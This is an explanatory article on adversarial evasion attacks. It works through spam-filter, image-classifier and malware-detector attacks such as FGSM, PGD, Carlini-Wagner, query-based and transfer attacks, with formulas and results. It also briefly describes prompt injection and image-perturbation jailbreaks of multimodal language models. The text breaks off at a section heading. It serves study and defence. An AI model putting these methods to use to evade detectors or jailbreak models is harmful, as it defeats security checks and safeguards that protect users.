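# Evasion attacks on image and pattern classifiers, and their return in multimodal language models

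## What is an evasion attack, and what kinds of model does it target?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that causes a wrong output or one the attacker chose. The attacker makes the change after training and does not alter the model. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda so that a person still sees a panda but the classifier outputs the name of another animal. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example more generally as a natural-looking input that is made by a small, well-crafted change to a real input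 and causes the network to answer wrongly.

The change is often small, but it does not have to be. A spammer who pads an advertisement with harmless words is evading a classifier, and so is a person who wears specially printed glasses in front of a face scanner.

### Evasion among other attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It lists evasion under predictive AI. An evasion attack takes place after the model is deployed and violates the system's integrity, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the answers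 the attacker wants. Other attacks target availability by putting the system out of service, or privacy by extracting the training data or the model.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the model is faulty before it receives any user input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data with a pattern and later adds the same pattern to the finished model's input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

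Prompt injection and jailbreaking belong to the generative half of the taxonomy. An application built on a language model typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in part of that stream, for instance on a web page that the application will fetch, and the model follows them. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get a model to break its developer's restrictions on its output.

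An attack can be both a jailbreak and an evasion attack, because jailbreaking is defined by its goal and evasion by its method. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) formulate jailbreaking a model that accepts images as a search for a small perturbation, just as in an attack on an image classifier, but with harmful text as the target output instead of a wrong label. The NIST index has no entry for evasion under generative AI, and researchers disagree about whether a crafted text prompt should count as an evasion attack.

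### A classifier in miniature

A toy spam filter has all the parts that an evasion attack acts on. Suppose the filter counts two words in each message and computes

z = 2 × (count of "prize") − 1 × (count of "meeting") − 1.

The filter is a classifier because it gives each message one of two labels. The number z is a logit, a raw score not yet converted into a probability. The filter needs only one logit because it has two labels; a classifier of animals computes one for each animal. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the logit into the probability of spam. The filter labels a message "spam" when z is above zero, which means the probability exceeds one half. The messages for which z is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line on a graph with one word count along each axis.

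A message that contains "prize" twice and "meeting" not at all has a logit of 3 and a spam probability of about 95%. The loss measures how far this output is from the right answer, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. If the message is spam, the loss is about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights (2, −1 and −1) so that the loss falls over many labelled messages.

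The gradient measures how fast a quantity changes as each input changes. For this logit, it is +2 for "prize" and −1 for "meeting". A spammer wants to keep "prize" in the message, so they add "meeting", which lowers the logit by one each time. Three additions put the message on the boundary. A fourth lowers the logit to −1 and the spam probability to about 27%, raises the loss to about 1.3, and gets the message through the filter. The spammer uses the same quantities as the filter's designer, but holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

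Many real filters have this form. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show that two popular kinds of spam filter both reduce to a set of weights and a threshold. Their filters had just under 290,000 features instead of two. The gradient of any such linear classifier is the same for every input. A neural network passes its input through many nonlinear steps, so its boundary is curved and its gradient differs from one input to the next. An attacker therefore has to recompute the gradient as the input changes.

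### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial product, but designers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some systems return a score for each label, which helps the attacker considerably, and others return only the label. An attacker may also compute the attack on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the real one. This relies on transfer, which is the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was computed on.

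The definition of a "black-box" attack varies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, class attacks that query the model as "gray-box", because the answers reveal something about it, and reserve "black-box" for attacks that rely on surrogate models. NIST follows the older convention and counts query attacks as black-box. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs, roughly what data it was trained on, and that its inputs are pixels.

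The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong output will do, or targeted, where only one chosen wrong output counts. For a model F, an input x, a perturbation δ and a loss L, Jain and colleagues write the two as

untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ), true output)

targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ), chosen output)

In both cases the size of δ must stay within a perturbation budget, ε. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels, as in the spam filter, but the targeted goal is usually harder when there are a thousand. In the older security literature, Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, to mean an attack on particular users or samples.

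### Measuring the change

Researchers commonly measure a perturbation to an image by the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm), by the Euclidean change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (L2), or by the number of pixels changed (L0). In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with brightness from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 8 gives an L∞ size of 8, an L2 size of 8 × √784 = 224, and an L0 size of 784. Changing a single pixel by 224 gives an L∞ size of 224, an L2 size of 224, and an L0 size of 1. The two changes have the same L2 size, but the first looks like a faint haze and the second like a conspicuous dot. A claim that a model withstands perturbations "of size ε" therefore means little unless the norm is given.

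Outside images, the natural measure of a change is often the number of edits. The attacker also faces constraints unrelated to visibility, since altered malware must still work and an altered spam message must still contain its sales pitch.

### From spam filters to deep networks

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described how spammers defeated early filters by inserting "non-spam" words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change made to it. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes no changes if that loss would exceed the gain.

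Lowd and Meek then measured how many words an attacker would have to add, using filters they built from half a million labelled Hotmail messages. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. An attacker without feedback could do the same by adding 150 words or fewer from a good word list. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. The more accurate of the two filters missed 31% less spam than the other, but it also gave many words large negative weights, and attackers look for such words. It still held up somewhat better against attackers without feedback, so the experiment does not show a simple trade-off between accuracy and security.

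Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers also began putting their text inside attached images. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and the spammers then added random noise to make the text hard to extract.

In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to attack more complex classifiers. The first was Biggio, Corona and colleagues, whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017) is the online copy of a 2013 conference paper. In a demonstration, they altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", changing the pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about six per pixel. Their main experiment used PDF files carrying malicious code. The detector counted keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. Adding five to ten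 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who didn't know the weights or the training data, and trained a surrogate model on 100 files instead, did only slightly worse.

The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues found that this was because the attack was weak. The networks' score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. The attack worked once they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

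The second group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, studied deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each picture, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after alterations that were hard to see. The group also tested classifiers on handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while computed perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

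Accounts differ on when the field began. Zhang and colleagues start it with the deep-network result, which they date to 2014. Biggio and Roli call that date a misconception and point to work on spam from a decade earlier. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits the 2013 malware paper with the first gradient-based evasion. The older work shows that the weakness is not limited to deep networks or to images.

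The range of targets has since widened. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on Android malware detectors, network intrusion detectors, video classifiers and financial models. For speech recognition, they cite Carlini and Wagner, who could turn a recording into a nearly identical one that the system transcribed as any sentence they chose. For face recognition, they cite Sharif and colleagues, whose printed eyeglass frames let the wearer escape recognition or pass for someone else.

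Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had been uncertain about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign that they had computed gradients.

### How language models take in text and pictures

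A text-only language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers learned in training. All later computation runs on embeddings. Layer by layer, the model combines information from different positions in the text through attention, which weights how much each token contributes to the processing of another. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

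At each step, a language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens, so the terms used for the spam filter also apply here. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then commonly train it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. This later training produces much of the behaviour that a jailbreak is meant to undo. The tokens in the model's input can only be replaced whole, unlike the pixels in an image, which can change by a single shade.

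A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The common design has three parts:

- An image encoder turns pixels into embeddings. Encoders of a widely used type cut the picture into a grid of square patches and compute one embedding for each. Many come from systems such as CLIP and SigLIP, whose developers trained them on pictures with captions so that a picture and its caption would receive similar embeddings.
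- A projector, often a small neural network or even a single matrix, converts the encoder's embeddings into lists of the length that the language model uses, and training adjusts it until the language model can make use of them.
- The language model takes the converted embeddings in sequence with those of the text tokens and predicts the answer one token at a time.

An encoder that splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches produces 24 × 24 = 576 embeddings. If the projector passes on all of them, the image takes up as many positions in the sequence as 576 text tokens. Unlike text embeddings, image embeddings are not looked up in a table and need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary.

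Some models use a different design. Jain and colleagues describe the general pattern as encoding, fusion and output, where fusion may simply place the embeddings side by side or may use separate attention between image and text. They also note that the encoders often come from models trained earlier on one kind of data and can carry over those models' adversarial weaknesses. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulate, 58 involve image or video input. The NIST taxonomy discusses multimodal models separately from its main categories, and Vassilev and colleagues warn in that discussion that perturbing the image alone can compromise a model.

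## How can a change too small to notice flip a classifier's answer?

A digital photograph contains so many numbers that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. The simplest example is a linear classifier that takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), which makes 150,528 values. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these values, as the toy spam filter did with word counts, and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero. Suppose some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

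An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. A step of 1/255 is one grey level, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. Each change raises the score by only about 0.00004, but together they raise it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is a logit that started at −3, the probability of "yes" goes from about 5% to about 95%.

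Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The chosen signs are therefore about 388 times as effective as random ones. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this kind of gap with handwritten digits, where computed perturbations did far more damage than much stronger noise.

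Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the argument in general form. With n input values, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε per value, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with n even though the budget per value stays the same. They compared the effect to steganography, the hiding of messages inside pictures, because a linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. They also argued that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. This theory is compared with its rivals in the next section.

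### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but within a small enough region around an image its loss changes almost linearly. For an image x with correct label y,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇L(x, y),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played in the linear case. Under an L∞ budget, each value may move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker gains most by moving every value the full distance, in whichever direction raises the loss:

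δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. (Under an L2 budget, the best step would be proportional to the gradient.) The attacker needs only one gradient, which takes little computation with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training. For a targeted attack, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

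The panda that opened the previous section is Goodfellow and colleagues' own demonstration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. They added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, about one grey level on GoogLeNet's input scale, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

They also tested whole data sets. The error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method is exact for a linear model, whose gradient has the same direction everywhere, so no other perturbation within the budget could have done more damage. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The budget for the digits was 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which a person can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues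 defended this budget by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. These error rates are evidence that the networks are fragile, but the evidence that a change can be too small to notice comes from the panda image.

### Projected gradient descent

The single step relies on a straight-line approximation, which gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

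1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep every value within the limits of a valid image.
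4. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, or until the loss stops rising.

Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels, the step is 2, and one pixel starts at 100, so it must end between 92 and 108. Four upward steps take it to 108. If the gradient still points up, a fifth step takes it to 110 and the projection returns it to 108. But the other pixels have also changed, so this pixel's gradient may now point down, in which case the fifth step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't make that correction because it takes only one step.

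The extra steps matter more when the attack must produce a particular label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared one-step and iterative attacks on Inception-v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They let each attack use as large a perturbation as it needed. When any wrong label would do, both methods succeeded on every image, with an average budget of about one grey level. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of images and the iterative method on 99%.

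The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD might get stuck on a low one and lead an attacker to conclude wrongly that the network is safe. To test this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of digits and small photographs. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but at nearly the same loss. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other such attacks. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak that no gradient leads to.

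### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner fixed the answer and looked for the smallest change that produces it. In the L2 version, their attack chooses δ to minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of the chosen label, or zero if the chosen label is already in the lead. If the logit for "panda" is 9, the logit for "gibbon" is 4 and the attacker wants "gibbon", f is 5. Once "gibbon" takes the lead f is zero, and only the size of the change still counts. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small the image never leaves its starting point, and if it is too large the search rushes across the boundary without regard to size. The attacker therefore runs the search repeatedly and looks for the smallest c that works.

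Using logits instead of probabilities makes this practical. When a network is confident, the probability of the attacker's label is close to zero and its gradient is tiny, but the gradient becomes large near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured a rise from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of roughly 500,000, so no single value of c suits both ends. The logits, by contrast, change almost linearly between the two images.

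Two further details keep the result a valid image. The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. This avoids having to cut values off at the limits, which can leave the search stuck. After the search, the attacker rounds every value to a whole grey level and, if rounding has made the attack fail, repairs it by changing one value at a time.

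On Inception-v3 the attack never failed. Its L∞ version could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The version that minimises the number of altered pixels changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels to produce a wrong label, and 410 to produce a randomly chosen one. The L2 and L∞ versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, but no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

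Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. The defence had made the network's logits about a hundred times larger, which caused the gradients of the probabilities to round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Earlier attacks had stopped because they had no gradient to follow, much as Biggio and colleagues' first attack on neural networks had. In both cases adversarial examples existed but the search failed to find them, so an attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is secure.

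### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found single perturbations that work on most images. The algorithm starts with an all-zero perturbation v and goes through a set of training images one by one. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra push that takes the image across the decision boundary, adds that push to v, and projects v back into the budget. It keeps making passes through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

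With a limit of 10 grey levels per pixel and 10,000 training images, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks classified them. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, changed the labels of over 30% of new images on GoogLeNet. The attacker computes the perturbation once and then only has to add it to each new picture, without access to the model.

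When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, they obtained quite different perturbations that worked about as well. The altered images also tended to end up with a few "dominant" labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so shifting many different images in the same direction moves them into the same region.

### Attacks that only send queries

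A black-box attacker cannot run backpropagation, but can estimate a gradient by changing the input and measuring how the scores change. The simplest way is to nudge one pixel value at a time. For the image of 150,528 values, nudging each value once up and once down would take about 300,000 queries per gradient, and PGD needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the values at once instead. They added a pattern u of random noise to the image and recorded the score of the target label, then subtracted the same pattern and recorded the score again. If the score is higher with the pattern added, the gradient points at least partly in the direction of u. Averaged over n patterns of strength σ, the estimate is

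g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] · u.

The gradient estimate is rough, but PGD uses only its signs, and later steps correct errors made in earlier ones. Ilyas and colleagues report that this approach took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods of estimating gradients.

Commercial systems often return less than a full list of scores. If the attacker sees scores only for the top few labels, the target label will usually not be among them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture that really belonged to the target category and moved it step by step towards the image they wanted to disguise, keeping the target label on the list throughout. If the system returns labels without scores, the attacker can make a substitute score by sending many noisy copies of the image and counting how often the target label survives. Every reading of this substitute costs many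 queries. They tested all three situations on Inception-v3, with random target labels and a budget of about 13 grey levels:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Queries take time and cost money. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions, and at that price the median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 for one image. They did succeed against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that one of their examples took about 20,000 queries, with changes of up to 25.5 grey levels.

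Later attacks with access to the classifier's scores stopped using gradients. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo, Gardner and colleagues picked a random direction from a fixed set and either added it to the image or subtracted it, depending on which moved the score the right way. The method takes fewer than 20 lines of code and also worked on Google Cloud Vision. *Square Attack* (2019) also relies on random search. In untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, it had the lowest failure rate of the score-based attacks compared, and the next-best attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average. It even outperformed white-box PGD on several models. A gradient-free attack can beat a gradient-based one only if the gradients are a poor guide or the gradient-based attack is badly tuned, so black-box attacks are a useful check on white-box results.

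### Searching along the decision boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's output labels. The attack starts with an image to which the model already gives a label the attacker wants. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture from the target category for a targeted one. The attack then makes the image look more and more like the original while keeping the label wrong.

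In each round, the attacker first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then queries the model to check whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again. The attacker discards any move that restores the correct label. About half of the sideways steps should succeed if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, so the attacker shortens the steps when fewer do and lengthens them when more do.

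The results were close to those of gradient attacks. On Inception-v3, the median untargeted perturbation was slightly smaller than with the Carlini–Wagner attack and slightly larger than with DeepFool, a gradient method that steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary. Brendel and colleagues also applied the attack to two commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities. The attack again needs many queries, because each answer gives so little information.

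Many later label-only attacks kept the image close to the boundary throughout. *Triangle Attack* (2021) rejects this restriction. Its experiments added a search that moved the image back to the boundary after each step, and the success rate fell steadily as that search used more of the queries.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who can't make many queries, or fears that thousands of near-identical images will attract attention, can compute the attack on a surrogate model and send the target only the finished image. Universal perturbations transfer between networks to some extent. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on the VGG-19 network changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the five other networks they tried.

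Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete current measurements in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions, using 1,000 images, a limit of 16 grey levels on the changes and, in most cases, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine them through attention. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified in untargeted attacks.

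| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative gradient sign, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF (seeks flat regions of high loss) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| OPS (varies image and surrogate) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

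On the surrogate, the iterative attack is twice as successful as the single step, but it is less successful on every other model in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit features of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Most of the better methods are designed to prevent this. Momentum averages the current gradient with earlier ones, which steadies the direction of the steps. Other attacks compute gradients on resized, shifted, rotated or blended copies of the image, so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact view. MEF searches for points where the loss is also high nearby, on the reasoning that a slightly different model will then have a high loss there too. OPS applies transformations and random perturbations to the image while computing the attack, and is the strongest untargeted method in the comparison.

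Attacking several surrogates at once also helps. A basic attack computed jointly on four convolutional networks misled ViT on 32.2% of images, while the momentum attack computed on ResNet-50 alone misled it on 14.5%.

Targeted transfer is much harder, because two models may misclassify the same image but give it different wrong labels. One method produced the chosen label in every case on ResNet-50 but in only 0.9% of cases on ViT. The best targeted attack in the comparison succeeded in 80.5% of cases on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

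The success rates in the table count every wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made on the unaltered picture, so the lowest ones may overstate the attack's effect. The budget of 16 grey levels is about ten times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed for a targeted attack with full access. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did no better than older ones that the newer methods' inventors had left out of their comparisons. They also criticise studies that test images at a precision no image file can store, since rounding may weaken the attack. Even so, the best untargeted attacks now transfer from one family of classifiers to another most of the time. A later section covers the separate problem of transfer to commercial models that answer in text.

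### When the altered file must still work

Small changes to a malicious program's bytes may stop it from running, whereas a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a picture. The PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues applies the same mathematics under that constraint. The detector counted about 100 different keywords, and the attacker could only increase those counts. Adding keywords is easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to the end of a file, with new objects and keywords, and leave the earlier contents in place. The attack therefore minimises the detector's score without lowering any count or exceeding a limit on the total number of additions.

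Under an L∞ budget on an image, the attacker changes every value a little. When the budget instead limits the total number of additions, the attacker does best against a linear detector by repeatedly adding the keyword that most strongly suggests a harmless file. In most runs this was "Linearized", which marks a file arranged for quick viewing over the web. The attack added it until the count reached 100, the maximum the detector recorded, and then moved to the next most useful keyword. Because counts must be whole numbers, the attacker can't take a small step along the gradient and instead uses the gradient to choose which permitted addition to make next.

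Biggio and colleagues pushed each file's score past the decision boundary, as low as the limit allowed, because a file that only just passes would fail again if the defender moved the threshold slightly. They also found that the term pulling each file towards known harmless ones, which the attack needed against neural networks, hindered it against the linear detector because it led the search along a less direct route that used up more additions.

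An image attacker can send the computed pixel values directly, but a malware attacker has to build a file that has the computed features. This is straightforward for keyword counts, because inserting comments raises one count and adding pages raises another, without changing the malicious code. Biggio and colleagues point out that it is much harder for some other features, such as counts of short overlapping sequences, because one insertion changes many counts at once.

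Some detectors can be evaded with cruder changes. *PDF-Malware* (2021) describes a neural network trained on a collection in which the infected files contained little except the malicious code. Infected files evaded the network more than 98% of the time when they were padded with enough empty objects to look as full as normal files, and the attack used no gradients. The network had evidently learned to associate nearly empty files with malware, a pattern that held in the collection but that an attacker can easily change.

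Every malicious PDF must contain a working exploit, which also limits the attacker. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a detector could use this limit by accepting only files that closely resemble known legitimate ones. An attacker would then have to imitate a legitimate file in every feature the detector measures, which the exploit may make impossible. The researchers expect such a detector to reject more harmless files too.

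## Why do accurate classifiers have this weakness?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a classifier that does well on new photographs fails on slightly altered ones. Some attribute the failure to the way networks respond to their inputs, and others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns in the training data, or the way a network stores what it has learned. More than one of these explanations could be correct, and none is generally accepted.

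### Linearity in many dimensions

The success of the fast gradient sign method supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks behave too much like linear models, because a step based on a single gradient would rarely work if the network's response curved sharply. But in a linear classifier, the evidence for the right answer adds up across pixels just as the perturbation's effect does, so linearity alone does not explain why the perturbation outweighs that evidence.

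High dimension and linearity make fragility possible, but whether a classifier is fragile also depends on what it learns. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which the task is to tell almost black images from almost white ones, each with 3,072 values on a scale from −1 to 1. A linear classifier can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every value. Nakkiran then trained a neural network, ResNet-18, on 10,000 of these images, about a tenth of them with the wrong label. A change of 0.01, little more than one grey level, flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the training data, but it became fragile while memorising the wrong labels, which requires an output that changes steeply between similar images.

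### When geometry makes the weakness unavoidable

Other explanations don't depend on the network. If data points fill a high-dimensional sphere or cube evenly, and a classifier divides it into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a region with a different label. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises several such proofs, which rely on a property called concentration of measure.

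Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial case. Each data point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Suppose that it gets one point in a million wrong on the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from the other points is a single round cap, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains. In d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on this sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so a cap of that size begins about 4.75/√d from the plane that cuts the sphere in half. With the 150,528 values of an ordinary colour image, the distance is

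4.75 / √150,528 ≈ 0.012.

At least half the points on the sphere are therefore within about 0.012 of a misclassified point, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

This result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The rule "outer sphere if the distance from the centre exceeds 1.15" is always right, and no change smaller than 0.15 can make it wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the data to construct a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, but reports that standard networks are extremely hard to make robust on this task when the dimension is large. The spheres thus show how a tiny error rate can coexist with an error near almost every point, but not that robust classification is impossible.

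In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to the cube, which suits images better because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They proved that most data points have adversarial examples nearby, as long as the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the cube. They found such results harder to prove for L∞ budgets, which many image attacks use.

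Real photographs appear to be far too concentrated for the theorem to guarantee much. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of independent directions in which photographs of one category vary. They divided the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances in each direction, which gives n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. For ImageNet categories they found roughly 20, out of 150,528 possible directions.

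Dimension may still matter in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that input dimension affects both whether adversarial examples arise and how well an attacker can choose the resulting label. A later section discusses the related hypothesis that classifiers have this weakness because their inputs are far larger than their outputs.

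Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause in the images that a network accepts as members of a category, rather than in real photographs. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, each made up of 3,072 values. The images that a standard network accepted varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a category. A set that large comes close to every point in the space, so a small change to any picture would be enough to make the network classify it as a cat. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, behaved similarly, and the set of images it matched to a string of gibberish was about as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

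The explanation predicts that more robust networks accept a smaller variety of images, and this held across 18 networks. The most robust ones accepted images that varied in about 250 directions. For a few categories, images made by altering noise became recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. But the measurement depends on fragility. Noise varies in every direction, and a fragile network accepts it after a small change, so the accepted images keep most of that variety. The large number of directions may therefore reflect the weakness more than explain it.

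### The experiment with wrong labels

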